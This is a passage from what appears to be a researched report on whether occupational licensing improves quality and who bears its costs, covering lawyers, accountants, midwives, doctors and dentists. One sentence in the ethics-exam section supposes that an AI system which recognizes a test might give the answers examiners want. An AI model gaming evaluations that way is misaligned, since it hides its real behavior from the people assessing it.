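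Differences between disciplinary systems could easily hide an effect of the pass mark. Markovic's figures for 2015 to 2017 show 4.2 complaints a year per hundred lawyers in Delaware and 13.0 in Louisiana, although both states make even experienced lawyers from elsewhere take their exam. Louisiana's lawyers seem unlikely to behave three times as badly as Delaware's. States differ in how easily clients can complain, how readily officials bring charges, and whether they issue private reprimands that never enter the public record. A state's current pass mark also may not be the one that its disciplined lawyers had to meet, since the average lawyer in the Wisconsin cases had been practising for more than 23 years.

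Comparisons within one state avoid most of these problems, but they still measure quality by discipline. Clients often do not know that their lawyer has made a mistake, because legal advice is hard for them to judge even after they receive it. Officials dismiss about 87% of complaints before a hearing, some because they are groundless and others perhaps because they are hard to prove. A lawyer in a large firm that advises companies also has fewer chances to attract a complaint than a solo divorce lawyer.

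Lawyers are mostly disciplined for things other than incompetence. Only 4% of violations in Connecticut and 12.9% of decisions in the Wisconsin cases involved the duty of competence. Lawyers more often got into trouble for neglecting a client, failing to return calls, mishandling money or charging improper fees. A lawyer who drafts poor contracts throughout a career may never be disciplined. The bar exam may therefore improve legal work in ways that none of these studies could detect, even if it has no effect on discipline. But in about a century, its defenders have not shown that it does.

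### A fifth year of college for accountants

American accounting provides a test of compulsory training, because states raised the education requirement for certified public accountants (CPAs) while still requiring the same national exam. Candidates had needed 120 credit hours of college, usually four years of study. Florida raised this to 150 hours in the 1980s, in effect adding a fifth year, and every other American jurisdiction eventually did the same.

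The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national association, promoted the change after Congress held hearings on why failed companies had received clean audits. In 1988, 84% of its voting members backed a 150-hour requirement for new members. Most states did not require the extra hours to be in accounting or business, partly so that four-year colleges without master's programs could provide them. A future auditor could meet the requirement with a second major in another subject.

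*Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) estimates the effect of requiring a fifth year of college by comparing states that adopted the rule in different years. The number of people taking the CPA exam for the first time fell by about 15%. The number who passed all four sections at one sitting also fell, which suggests that the rule discouraged strong candidates as well as weak ones. Strong candidates lose more in earnings by spending another year in college, because they have better jobs to go to.

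To find out whether the remaining accountants were better, Barrios collected the online résumés of more than 23,000 CPAs in 11 states. Those who had to meet the 150-hour rule did not get promoted faster, become partners sooner or stay longer at their firms. They left public accounting at about the same rate as those who did not, and their job descriptions, which Barrios used as a crude sample of their writing, were no more sophisticated. People with master's degrees did get promoted faster, so the résumé data could be used to detect at least some differences in quality. Barrios published a peer-reviewed version in 2022 with the same main findings.

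Promotion is an imperfect measure of quality. If the extra year made every new accountant a little better, but firms still promoted the same number each year, nobody would move up faster. Misconduct is closer to what clients and investors care about. Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants?* reports that Andrew Sutherland, Matthias Uckert and Felix Vetter found no reduction in CPA misconduct under the rule, and no improvement in how employers saw CPAs. Together these studies are fairly strong evidence that requiring a fifth year kept people out and did little for quality.

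States are now relaxing the 150-hour rule. In May 2025 the AICPA and the association of state accountancy boards, NASBA (2025), approved a model law that adds another route to the license. It requires an ordinary bachelor's degree in accounting, two years of experience and a pass in the CPA exam (Liger-Burton, 2025, *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility*). The older routes require only one year of experience. By spring 2026, 38 states had introduced new routes and ten more were working on changes, according to CFO Brew's *RIP 150-hour rule*. Maryland's new route took effect on October 1, 2026.

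Supporters of these laws mostly want to relieve a shortage of accountants, so their support is not an admission that the fifth year of college failed. The laws do complicate the cartel explanation, since the association that raised the barrier is now helping to lower it. But its members include partners in accounting firms, who employ new CPAs as well as compete with them, and who may want more recruits when staff are scarce. The states have all kept the exam. Because they are changing their education rules at different times, researchers should be able to test whether a second year of experience improves quality more than a fifth year of college did.

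### Competence and honesty

Gray and colleagues studied doctors soon after their training, so their result does not show how long a good score remains informative. Between 2011 and 2018, disciplined California lawyers who retook the bar exam passed in 37 of 360 attempts. Anderson and Muller treat this as further evidence that weak candidates become bad lawyers. It may equally show how much any lawyer forgets, since Anderson and Muller had no comparison group of experienced lawyers with clean records.

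Exams are much worse at detecting dishonesty than at measuring knowledge. A surgeon can use the same knowledge to spare a patient an unnecessary operation or to recognize that the patient would survive one and pay for it. Death rates would not expose a surgeon who fuses the spines of people who did not need surgery either, because his patients are healthier than average and his results may look excellent. So even the best evidence for medical exams is almost no help in judging whether high scorers are more loyal to their patients.

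Most American states require lawyers to pass an ethics test on the rules of professional conduct. Markovic cites an unpublished estimate by Rozema that adopting the test reduced misconduct by about 20%. If that is right, some misconduct comes from ignorance, as when a new lawyer does not realize that a client's money must stay in a separate account. The test can correct that kind of mistake, but it cannot identify a lawyer who knows the rule and will take the money anyway when he needs it, because he can work out which answer the examiners want and give it. An AI system that recognizes a test might do the same.

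## Does licensing make clients safer?

Licensing can raise the average quality of practitioners and still harm the public, if people who cannot find or afford a licensed practitioner go to someone worse or do without. Studies of exam scores and disciplinary action against lawyers don't measure this harm, so a better test is the harm among everyone who needed the service. By that test, licensing midwives in the early twentieth century probably saved many mothers' lives. Most studies of other occupations have found no clear gain in quality from stricter licensing rules.

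### Midwives in the early twentieth century

In 1900 midwives attended about half of American births, usually in the mother's home, and many had no formal training. About 700 women died for every 100,000 births. The leading cause was puerperal fever, a bacterial infection that birth attendants could carry between patients on their hands and clothes.

Doctors and health officials blamed midwives, and some doctors wanted to abolish them. The evidence against midwives was poor. Studies from the time found that more mothers died when a doctor attended the birth than when a trained midwife did, although doctors may have seen more of the difficult births. Doctors also competed with midwives for patients, and the midwives, many of them Black or foreign-born, had little political influence. This fits the cartel account of who campaigns for licensing, but the laws may still have helped.

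*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) tested whether licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths. States began licensing midwives in different years, and 18 of them have death statistics from both before and after the change. Suppose maternal deaths fall from 700 to 600 per 100,000 births in a state that starts licensing, and from 700 to 645 in states that do not change their laws. If the first state would also have reached 645 without its law, the law prevented 45 deaths per 100,000 births, a reduction of about 7%.

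Midwife licensing reduced maternal deaths by an estimated 7–8% between 1900 and 1940, or roughly 44 deaths per 100,000 births. This average covers all mothers, including those who saw a doctor. If midwives attended 40% of births, as they did before the First World War, deaths among their patients would have had to fall by about 18% to produce it. The estimate also includes any women who lost their midwife because of the law, so if licensing left some mothers without care, the gains to others outweighed the harm.

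The main risk in this design is that states may have started licensing midwives while improving hygiene in other ways. Deaths from other infections should then have fallen too, but Anderson and colleagues found no such fall in deaths from tetanus or from sepsis unrelated to childbirth. Maternal deaths had not been falling unusually fast in these states before the laws. Deaths of young women attributed to other causes did not rise afterwards, as they might have if birth attendants had begun disguising deaths in childbirth on death certificates.

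The researchers used states that already licensed midwives as comparisons for states that licensed them later. Because the effect seems to have grown over the years, this probably makes the estimate too low.

The laws set very different requirements. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. Wisconsin required a diploma from a midwifery school and an exam.

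| Main requirement for a license | Number of states | Estimated reduction in maternal deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction, usually from a public health nurse | 8 | 5% |
| An exam | 5 | 5% |
| Graduation from a midwifery school | 5 | 13% |

Requiring an exam seems to have added nothing to the effect of basic instruction. NBER's *Licensing of Midwives and Maternal Mortality* (2016), a summary of an earlier draft, reported a larger effect where states required an exam or a diploma, but the published estimates suggest a larger effect only for the diploma. Even that difference could be due to chance, since it depends on five states.

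The evidence that licensing reduced deaths is better for the licenses that were easiest to get, such as those for midwives. Their training was cheap and mostly covered what not to do. They learned to keep clean, to avoid interfering with a normal birth, and to recognize when they needed a doctor. In South Carolina they also had to attend four births under a nurse's supervision.

The estimated reduction in maternal deaths was about 9% in cities and 3.5% in the countryside, and the rural figure could easily be due to chance. Officials reportedly enforced the licensing laws more strictly in cities, which would explain the gap if it is real. The reduction was also concentrated in states with large Black populations, where more mothers relied on midwives. That is what we would expect if the laws worked by improving midwives' care, although separate death rates for white and nonwhite mothers were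 too imprecise to confirm it.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of banning unlicensed practice from the effect of the training that came with it, and the training may account for most of the benefit. Anderson and colleagues cite research from Zambia in which teaching traditional birth attendants about newborn care sharply reduced deaths in the first week of life. A state could have offered similar lessons without banning anyone from practising, but a midwife who did not know that her hands could spread infection might have seen no reason to take a voluntary course.

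The licensing laws do not seem to have caused a shortage of professional midwives. Their number rose slightly after licensing, but the increase could be due to chance. The census mostly missed women who helped at one or two births a year, so nobody knows how many of them stopped.

### The Flexner Report and the closure of medical schools

In 1910 the educator Abraham Flexner published a survey of medical schools in the United States and Canada for the Carnegie Foundation, an educational charity. He had visited every school and found that many admitted almost anyone who could pay and taught with hardly any laboratories or patients. The Flexner Report advised closing all but 28 of the American schools, according to *The Effect of Flexner-Era Medical School Closures on Physician Geographic Distribution* (Schmick, 2022). Closures and mergers reduced the number of schools by 40% between 1905 and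 1915.

The decline began before the report, as standards for medical education were rising. Licensing boards helped enforce them. In most states, boards could refuse to license graduates of schools they considered inferior, which made those schools' diplomas nearly worthless.

In the working paper *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era*, Clay, Miller and colleagues (2025) estimated how the closures affected patients. New doctors mostly settled near the school where they had trained, so a county near several large schools that closed lost more of its future doctors than a county near schools that survived. The researchers compared how the number of doctors and the death rate changed across these counties between 1900 and 1930.

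Medical school closures reduced the number of doctors per head by 4% in areas within 300 miles, even though some doctors moved in and others put off retirement. Infant mortality fell by 8%, and mortality among everyone else fell by 4%. Clay and colleagues suggest that patients may have been better off with fewer doctors because the missing ones would have been badly trained.

Bad training alone could explain the 8% drop in infant mortality only if it was remarkably deadly. If the missing doctors had cared for 4% of infants, those infants would have had to die at nearly three times the average rate. The 4% may understate how much the closures changed who practised, however, because experienced doctors replaced some of the new graduates who never came. An earlier version of the research, *Medical School Closures and Health Care Market Adjustment* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2023), found that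 by 1930 the average county had lost 10% of its young doctors but only 3% of all its doctors.

The earlier version, which counted closures within 200 miles rather than 300, also estimated smaller reductions in mortality, 4.2% for infants and 3% overall. So the direction of the effect seems more certain than its size.

Other changes could have contributed. Cleaner water and safer milk were reducing infant deaths in the same years, and if deaths happened to fall faster in counties near the closing schools, the closures would wrongly appear to be the cause. The surviving schools were also teaching better, so patients may have benefited from better new doctors as well as fewer bad ones. The 2023 version also found that practical nurses, who had less training than professional nurses, became more common where schools closed. Some patients may have done better with more nursing and less treatment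 from doctors, which could be dangerous at the time.

### Nurse practitioners

Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with graduate training who diagnose and treat patients. Their scope of practice, meaning the tasks their license permits, varies among American states. Some states let them work independently, while others require a doctor's supervision or restrict the drugs they may prescribe. Opponents of independence argue that care may suffer because nurse practitioners train for much less time than doctors.

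*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) found no decline in quality where states had relaxed their rules on nurse practitioners, although stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3–16%. However, one of its measures of quality was infant mortality. Few infant deaths depend on who wrote a prescription, so nurse practitioners could provide somewhat worse care than doctors without affecting that measure.

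Studies using other measures mostly find the same. The research summary site EconoFact describes a comparison of states that found no association between stricter laws and better primary care for Medicare patients. A review by NCSBN (2024), the national council of state nursing boards, lists a 2004 randomized trial by Lenz and colleagues. The trial found no difference in outcomes or satisfaction between patients of nurse practitioners and patients of primary care doctors. Randomization matters here because patients with harder problems might otherwise choose a doctor.

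Research on childbirth has found a similar result. According to Anderson and colleagues, a 2017 study by Sara Markowitz and others found that requiring doctors to supervise certified nurse-midwives had no effect on birth weight or injuries to babies but made caesarean sections more likely.

These studies are good evidence against many of the restrictions on nurse practitioners, but they don't show that patients would be safe with untrained providers, because they compare one licensed profession with another. Nurse practitioners have licenses and graduate degrees of their own, and they can send a difficult case to a doctor.

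### Home repairs

Home improvement is less like medicine, and customers can judge much of the work themselves. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied a website where customers ask for quotes from painters, electricians and other tradespeople. The data included more than a million requests from 2015, according to *Research*, an article in the builders' trade magazine JLC.

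The website checked licenses and displayed the ones it had verified. The researchers used differences in when licenses appeared on the site to estimate whether displaying a license attracted customers. It had little effect compared with reviews and prices. There was some evidence that customers used reviews as a substitute for licenses, and a separate consumer survey supported the main finding.

The researchers also compared states and trades with stricter and looser licensing rules. Where the rules were stricter, there was less competition and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied. In an earlier version of the paper, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) measured satisfaction by customers' ratings and by whether customers used the website again.

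These measures work well for painting but badly for wiring. A customer can see uneven paint before writing a review, but may give five stars to an electrician whose faulty connection starts a fire three years later. So the study is fairly strong evidence that stricter rules do not improve the parts of the work that customers notice, but it provides little evidence about safety, which is the usual reason for licensing electricians.

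### The wider research

The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists 29 studies, or pairs of closely related ones, on licensing and quality. The Institute is a law firm that campaigns against licensing laws and sues governments to overturn them. The list includes two of its own reports, *Blooming Nonsense*, on florists, and another on tour guides. The list is still a useful index, since it also includes studies that favor licensing, such as the one on midwives. Its latest entry is from 2022, so it leaves out the medical school closures.

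The Institute classifies each study by whether licensing had a positive, mixed or negative relationship with quality, or no effect.

| Occupations | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Teaching | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Real estate | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Accounting | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 9 | 12 | 3 |

The totals do not support a general claim that licensing improves quality, but they are not conclusive. A study may report no effect because licensing had none or because the study was too small to detect one. More than a quarter of the list concerns teachers, and none of it concerns lawyers or engineers. Three of the five positive results concern real estate agents and rely on complaints or disciplinary actions, which are weak measures of quality.

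Dentistry is a better test because researchers could examine teeth. Anderson and colleagues describe a 2000 study in which Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the dental health of new Air Force recruits. Recruits who grew up in the states with the strictest licensing rules had no better teeth than the others, although basic dental work cost more in those states. But even the most lenient states licensed dentists, so the study did not compare licensing with no licensing.

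### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between midwives and dentists probably comes from who clients would have seen otherwise. Before licensing, a mother might have been attended by a neighbor who knew nothing about infection, whereas a patient who loses access to the most strictly selected dentist still sees someone who went to dental school. Nearly every state already licensed doctors by the time of the medical school closures, but states were still licensing graduates of terrible schools, so stricter requirements may have saved lives.

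To make clients safer, a licensing requirement also has to teach something that works. Midwives could learn in a few lessons to keep clean and to call for help, and both prevented deaths. States required accountants to take a fifth year of college, but it could be in almost any subject. Requiring a trained nurse practitioner to find a supervising doctor may not teach her anything. Regulators need to know what good practice is before they can require it. A midwifery exam written before anyone understood infection might have rewarded candidates for learning dangerous habits.

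A license can prevent more harm where mistakes are deadly, and its effect is easier to study where that harm is common. In 1910, deaths in childbirth were common enough for a 7% reduction to show up in state statistics. Electrical fires and bridge collapses are also severe, but so rare that a license could prevent a large share of them without a detectable change in any one state.

Clients may also have other ways to identify bad practitioners. Homeowners could read reviews from earlier customers, but mothers in 1910 had little evidence for judging a midwife. Licensed midwives in southern states attended four or five births a year. At the average death rate, a midwife attending five births a year would lose one mother about every 29 years. A midwife with twice that death rate would lose one about every 14 years, and neighbors could hardly tell her from a careful but unlucky one. State officials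 with records of thousands of births had a much better chance of learning what killed mothers.

Instead of imposing a ban, officials can publish what they know, but people may ignore it. The Flexner Report publicly warned about bad medical schools. *Reporting versus Reputation* (Andrews, 2022) used it to study whether such warnings can make patients switch between licensed doctors, and concluded that the main obstacles are patients' existing beliefs and doctors' established reputations. Patients who had long trusted a doctor had little reason to look up where he had trained.

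These explanations are plausible, but researchers have not tested them against one another. Before licensing, midwifery had untrained practitioners, frequent deaths, poorly informed clients and a cheap remedy available. With so few studies of comparable quality, we can't tell how much of the benefit would remain if one of these conditions were missing.

### What about surgeons?

Most of these studies compare stricter rules with looser ones, so they don't directly address whether surgeons need a license at all. If surgeons train for ten years, an eleventh year may add almost nothing even though the first ten are essential. Midwifery is unusual because states went from no regulation to some, and midwives' first few lessons seem to have produced much of the gain.

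Researchers cannot easily repeat the midwifery study for doctors, because most medical licensing laws are older than the Census Bureau's annual death statistics, which began in 1900 with figures from only ten states. A 2005 study by Marc Law and Sukkoo Kim compared states using an index of how strict their requirements for doctors were. Stricter states had fewer deaths from appendicitis, which doctors treat by surgery and which strikes more or less at random. But the study used death rates from only three years, 1910, 1920 and 1930, and other improvements in medical care could explain the result. Anderson and colleagues, who discuss the study, conclude that whether licensing doctors improves health is still an open question.

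No American state has recently stopped licensing surgeons, so modern surgery offers no natural experiment. If a state did stop, hospitals would still decide who could operate there, and they would want to avoid lawsuits. The added danger to patients would depend on how well hospitals chose and whether untrained people could operate elsewhere.

Some critics oppose government licensing even in medicine. In *Health Care Workforce Reform*, published by the Cato Institute, Svorny and Cannon (2020) argue that licensing blocks access to care by raising prices and reducing the supply of clinicians. The research on nurse practitioners supports part of their case, because it suggests that states prevent trained nurses from doing work they can do safely. It doesn't support letting untrained people perform surgery, because the nurses studied were trained and none was replacing a surgeon.

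## Who pays for licensing, and who gains?

Licensed workers usually earn more than similar workers without a license. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) assembled surveys covering 44 countries and put the difference at 6–19%. But workers give up time and money to get a license, so higher pay does not necessarily leave them better off. Clients also pay more, though they may get better work. In American occupations that only some states license, the best available estimate is that workers and clients both lose on average. The people most likely to gain are those already doing the job when the law passes, because they get the higher pay without the extra training.

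### What a fall in employment reveals

Kleiner and Soltas made this estimate in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2022), using a model of how people choose jobs. The peer-reviewed version (2023) has the same main results.

Dispensing opticians, who fit glasses to a prescription, are a typical case, because only 21 of the 50 states license them. Suppose opticians earn $50,000 and a state starts to require training that costs each of them the equivalent of $3,000 a year over a career. Fewer people want the job at the old wage, so opticians become scarcer and their pay rises. If customers don't value the training, pay might reach only $52,000, and some people will choose another occupation. If customers value it highly, they might bid pay up to $55,000, and more people will want to be opticians than before.

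If employment falls, the extra pay has not covered the cost of the training. Kleiner and Soltas judge the effect on consumers by total spending on the occupation's work. They assume that consumers can switch fairly easily to other services, so spending falls when the work becomes worse value.

One study used survey data on more than 600,000 American workers from 2015 to 2018 to compare each occupation in each state with the same occupation elsewhere and with other occupations in the same state. Licensing an entire occupation raised hourly wages by 15% and weekly hours per worker by 3%, but reduced employment by 29%. It also delayed young workers' entry by about 1.1 years.

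The last step converts these changes into losses of "occupational surplus", the total gain to workers and consumers from trading the occupation's services. The full model, which has to fit the results for wages, hours and employment together, implies a somewhat smaller fall in employment, about 24%.

| Group | What changes | Conversion | Loss of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Employment falls by about 24% | Divide by 3 | 8.1% |
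| Consumers | Spending falls by about 5.8% | Multiply by 0.6 | 3.5% |
| Both | | | 11.6% |

Workers therefore bear about 70% of the loss and consumers about 30%. The 3 reflects how readily people change occupations when pay changes. If people are reluctant to switch, the same fall in employment implies the job has become much less attractive. The 0.6 depends mainly on how easily consumers find substitutes. Kleiner and Soltas took both assumptions from earlier research, and other plausible values give a total loss of 8% to 22%.

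Consumers come close to breaking even. They pay about 15% more for licensed work, but they are willing to pay about 12% more for it, which offsets 80% of the price increase. The remaining loss could easily be due to chance. Workers do worse, because their higher wages cover only about 60% of the cost of the required training.

Practitioners who campaign for licensing can escape this loss because new requirements often exempt them. People who often change occupations lose more because they have fewer years to recover the cost. Licensing reduced employment by about half among the quarter of workers from the groups most likely to switch occupations, but had almost no effect on employment in the two least mobile quarters.

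*Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that licensing made workers 24% less likely to enter an occupation, mainly because of fees and minimum requirements for education and age. Licensing had no clear effect on their chance of leaving one.

### Where the estimate applies

Kleiner and Soltas excluded occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine and law, from their main estimates. When they let the effect vary by occupation, they found that consumers valued licensing more in occupations that more states license. Extending that pattern suggests that a license adds about 50% to what consumers will pay in occupations that every state licenses, and nothing in occupations that no state licenses. A 50% increase would probably make licensing worthwhile in the universally licensed occupations, but this estimate extrapolates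 beyond the data.

Willingness to pay is also a poor measure of value for credence goods. Patients may pay more for a licensed doctor because the license makes them safer or because they wrongly believe it does. They may also pay too little for training whose benefits they never notice. Kleiner and Soltas assume that consumers make neither mistake, and they leave out harm to third parties, such as passersby injured by a badly built wall.

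The employment result is less certain than the wage result. When Kleiner and Soltas compared only similar occupations within a state, the estimated fall in employment shrank to about 8% and could have been due to chance. They also don't fully know why some states license an occupation and others don't, so something else about those states could have affected employment.

### Limits on the number of doctors

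In medicine, the main limit on supply is the number of training places. *Physician Competition* (Gottlieb and Nicholson, 2026) reports that first-year places in American MD programs grew by 34% between 1980 and 2025, while the population grew by 50%. The number of people over 64, who need the most care, grew by 140%. There were 2.3 applicants for every place in 2025. The United States now has 2.7 practising doctors per thousand people, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

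After medical school, doctors must complete a residency, which is paid training in a hospital. A hospital that wants to train more residents in a specialty needs permission from a private committee made up mainly of doctors. Hospitals pay residents about the same in every specialty, so students who want to be dermatologists cannot compete for places by accepting lower pay. Gottlieb and Nicholson discuss two possible reasons why doctors in the best-paid specialties remain scarce. The committees may restrict places to keep incomes high, or hospitals may have little reason to add places when they cannot adjust residents' pay.

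Government policy also restricted the supply of doctors. Congress asked a committee for a forecast, and in 1981 the committee predicted a surplus of 145,000 doctors by 2000. Congress ended its subsidies to medical schools, and the number of MD graduates hardly changed until the mid-2000s. In 2005 a successor committee predicted a shortage, and schools began to expand. Since 1998 Medicare has also capped the number of residents it subsidizes at each hospital. So the shortage of training places is not by itself good evidence of a doctors' cartel, even though doctors benefited from the shortage.

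Other practitioners have filled part of the gap. The number of osteopathic medical schools, which grant a separate degree that also qualifies graduates as doctors, more than doubled after 2002. Twenty-seven states now let nurse practitioners work independently. A 2025 survey of large cities found an average wait of 23.5 days to see a family doctor, not much longer than the 20 days reported in 2009. The average across all types of doctor in the 2025 survey was 31 days. This fits the idea that nurse practitioners can relieve a shortage of family doctors but not of surgeons.

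### Does high pay only cover the cost of training?

Doctors can reply that their extra pay compensates them for their long training. Suppose a future doctor gives up $50,000 a year in earnings for ten years and then practises for 30. At 5% interest, she needs to earn about $41,000 a year more than she would have in another career to break even, before counting tuition, and that much of her pay is a return on her investment in training rather than a rent.

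The reply works fairly well for primary care. According to research that Gottlieb and Nicholson cite, primary care doctors earn slightly less than lawyers after accounting for training time and working hours. But lawyers may also earn rents from their licenses, in which case the comparison understates what doctors gain from licensing.

Training explains high pay much less well in the best-paid specialties. Orthopedic surgeons earned an average of $680,000 in 2024, while doctors in the three primary care specialties averaged between $265,000 and $326,000. A surgical residency usually lasts only a year or two longer than one in primary care, though some surgeons train further. If surgeons' pay merely made up for harder training, students would have little reason to prefer surgery, and residency places would be easy to get. But more than 20% of American MD graduates who applied only in dermatology,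 orthopedic surgery or plastic surgery in 2024 failed to get a place. This is good evidence that limits on entry raise these specialists' pay above what is needed to attract them.

High pay may also give practitioners more to lose by misconduct, but only if their profession actually takes licenses away.

### Licenses that stop at the state border

An American doctor who moves to another state, or treats patients there, usually needs a license from that state too. Some states now recognize licenses from any other state if the doctor's education and experience meet certain requirements. Yun taek Oh and Morris Kleiner (2025) studied seven of these states in *Does Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition Improve Patient Access?*, which they summarize in a brief for the Cato Institute. All seven had already joined an agreement that speeds up licensing among member states, so the researchers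 could separate the effect of recognition from the agreement's.

After states began recognizing medical licenses from other states, more people had a regular doctor, and fewer skipped seeing one because of the cost. Doctors opened additional practices in these states rather than moving there. Oh and Kleiner suggest that many had contracts that barred them from extra work near their main employer.

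Patients' access did not improve in Arizona, Kansas and Mississippi, which required doctors to become residents before recognizing their out-of-state licenses. Where a doctor lives has no obvious connection with competence, so the residency rule is hard to defend as protection for patients. However, the study measured access rather than quality of care, and recognition does not increase the total number of doctors. Recognition also covers only doctors who had already met another state's standards, so the study doesn't show that states could safely lower their standards.

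### Black doctors and lawyers

Entry rules sometimes fell hardest on Black students. Some southern states abolished diploma privilege, which let law graduates practise without an exam, to keep Black graduates out of the profession. South Carolina's university law graduates had this privilege. In 1947 the state opened a separate law school rather than admit Black students to the university, and within a few years it began to require an exam.

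Bar exams still exclude Black graduates more often than white graduates. A national study of students who entered law school in 1991 found that about 95% of graduates eventually passed, including about 97% of white graduates but only about 78% of Black graduates. Unequal schooling could account for much of the difference, so the gap doesn't prove that the exam tests the wrong things. But it does make it more troubling that there is only weak evidence that the exam protects clients. Markovic notes that courts have consistently rejected constitutional challenges to bar exams, although some judges have worried that states chose their pass marks unscientifically.

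In medicine, the higher standards of the Flexner era closed most of the schools that trained Black doctors. Of the seven that existed in 1910, Flexner recommended developing only Howard and Meharry, and the other five had closed by 1923. Many of the white schools that closed were also poor, but white students could apply to better ones, most of which rejected Black applicants. Many county medical societies in the South also excluded Black doctors into the 1960s, which could keep them from treating patients in local hospitals.

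Kendall Campbell and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the five closed schools could have trained roughly 28,000 to 35,000 more doctors by 2019. The projection assumes that the schools would have survived and grown, which is doubtful for some of them. Medical school closures in general seem to have reduced deaths on average, but the effect may have been different for Black patients, whom many white doctors refused to treat.

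In *Effects of Occupational Licensing Laws on Minorities* (2009), Marc Law and Mindy Marks examined licensing laws from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and found that they seldom reduced Black employment. Some laws seem to have increased it, especially where customers found quality hard to judge. A license may have helped Black practitioners prove their competence to people who would otherwise have assumed they had none.

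### The dentists and the teeth whiteners

Licensing boards can also use their powers to stop outsiders from offering a cheaper service. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were dentists elected by other dentists. Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by about 2003 salons and shopping-mall kiosks were doing it for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices rather than harm to customers. Eight of the ten people who served on the board during the dispute had earned substantial fees from whitening.

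Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters telling teeth whiteners and their suppliers to stop, and many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a license was a crime. It also urged mall operators to evict the kiosks. The whiteners left the market, even though state law did not specify whether whitening counted as dentistry and the board did not ask a court to decide.

Timothy Taylor, who edits the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, writes on his blog Conversable Economist that support for licensing often comes from "Baptists and bootleggers". The name refers to laws against alcohol, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the laws were good for business. In North Carolina, hardly anyone who complained to the board did so on moral grounds. Taylor recommends Janna Johnson's review *Occupational Licensing in the United States* (2026)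 as an introduction to the costs and benefits of licensing.

The Federal Trade Commission accused the North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners of illegally suppressing competition. The board answered that it was a state agency and therefore immune from antitrust law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. It held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises its decisions. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that states had put practitioners on medical and dental boards for more than a century, and that the board was a state agency even if it served dentists' interests.

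The ruling makes it riskier for a board to impose a restriction on its own, but it does not stop a legislature from passing the same one. Such restrictions are also hard to challenge under the Constitution. Later in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a Connecticut rule that allowed only dentists to shine a whitening lamp at a customer's teeth. Two of the three judges added that a state may favor one group of businesses over another even if its only reason is to protect that group.

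## Do professions discipline their own members?

American professions do discipline their members, but they seldom remove one. WTOP's *What Does It Take for an Attorney to Be Disbarred?* (2024) cites an American Bar Association estimate that fewer than 500 of almost 1.4 million lawyers were disbarred in 2021. At that rate, about one lawyer in 80 would be disbarred over a 35-year career. The rate may be low because nearly all lawyers behave well, because clients and colleagues don't report the ones who don't, or because the disciplinary bodies are too forgiving. Records of what happens to complaints give some idea of which explanation is right.

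### A complaint about a lawyer

In Illinois, a client who thinks her lawyer has kept her settlement money can complain to the Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC), an agency of the state's supreme court. Staff lawyers read the complaint and investigate if it describes possible misconduct. They can file charges only with the approval of a panel of two lawyers and one member of the public. A second panel with the same mix then holds a public hearing. Either side can appeal to a board of nine lawyers, and the supreme court decides the sanction.

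ARDC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) gives the numbers at each stage, for a state with 96,997 registered lawyers.

| Stage in Illinois, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Investigations opened | 5,586 |
| Lawyers under investigation | 3,964 |
| Lawyers whom a panel voted to charge | 57 |
| Formal complaints filed with the hearing board | 48 |
| Sanctions by the supreme court | 63 |
| Disbarments and suspensions with no end date | about 31 |

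The number of lawyers who lost their licenses indefinitely was less than 1% of the number under investigation, though the rows do not follow a single set of cases. Some investigations take more than a year, and some cases go straight to the court, as when a lawyer agrees to disbarment or another state has already punished him.

Many complaints deserve to fail. Half come from clients or former clients, and about a quarter from the opposing party in a case, who may be angry at losing. More than half of the complaints that staff disposed of were closed after a first reading. The complaints that lead to formal charges also differ in kind. Neglect, incompetence and poor communication make up 45% of all complaints, but 65% of formal charges allege fraud or deceit. A lawyer who ignores phone calls is more likely to be advised on running an office than suspended.

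Other states filter complaints in much the same way. Massachusetts processed 3,773 complaints in 2025 and referred about 5% for formal investigation, according to *After the Complaint* (2026), an article in Harvard Law School's magazine The Practice. Mississippi's disciplinary office is part of the bar association, an arrangement that more than 20 states use. A committee in Mississippi can issue a private reprimand, which future clients will not hear about. A lawyer who appeals one may have to accept a public hearing.

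*Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide*, a Lawyers Mutual summary of ABA figures, reports 83,073 complaints in 45 states and the District of Columbia in 2018. Disciplinary bodies publicly sanctioned 2,872 lawyers that year and disbarred 631 of them, roughly one disbarment for every 130 complaints.

### A complaint about a doctor

State medical boards receive complaints from patients, other doctors, hospitals and government agencies. The board investigates, holds a hearing if necessary, and votes on a sanction. *About Physician Discipline*, a guide by the Federation of State Medical Boards, lists penalties that include fines, compulsory courses, probation, limits on what the doctor may do, and suspension or revocation of the doctor's license. A board can suspend a doctor immediately if patients are in danger, but otherwise it must respect the doctor's right to a fair hearing.

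Licensing boards and hospitals can also look up a doctor in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database, but the public cannot. Since 1990, hospitals have had to report certain disciplinary actions against doctors to the database, and insurers have had to report malpractice payments.
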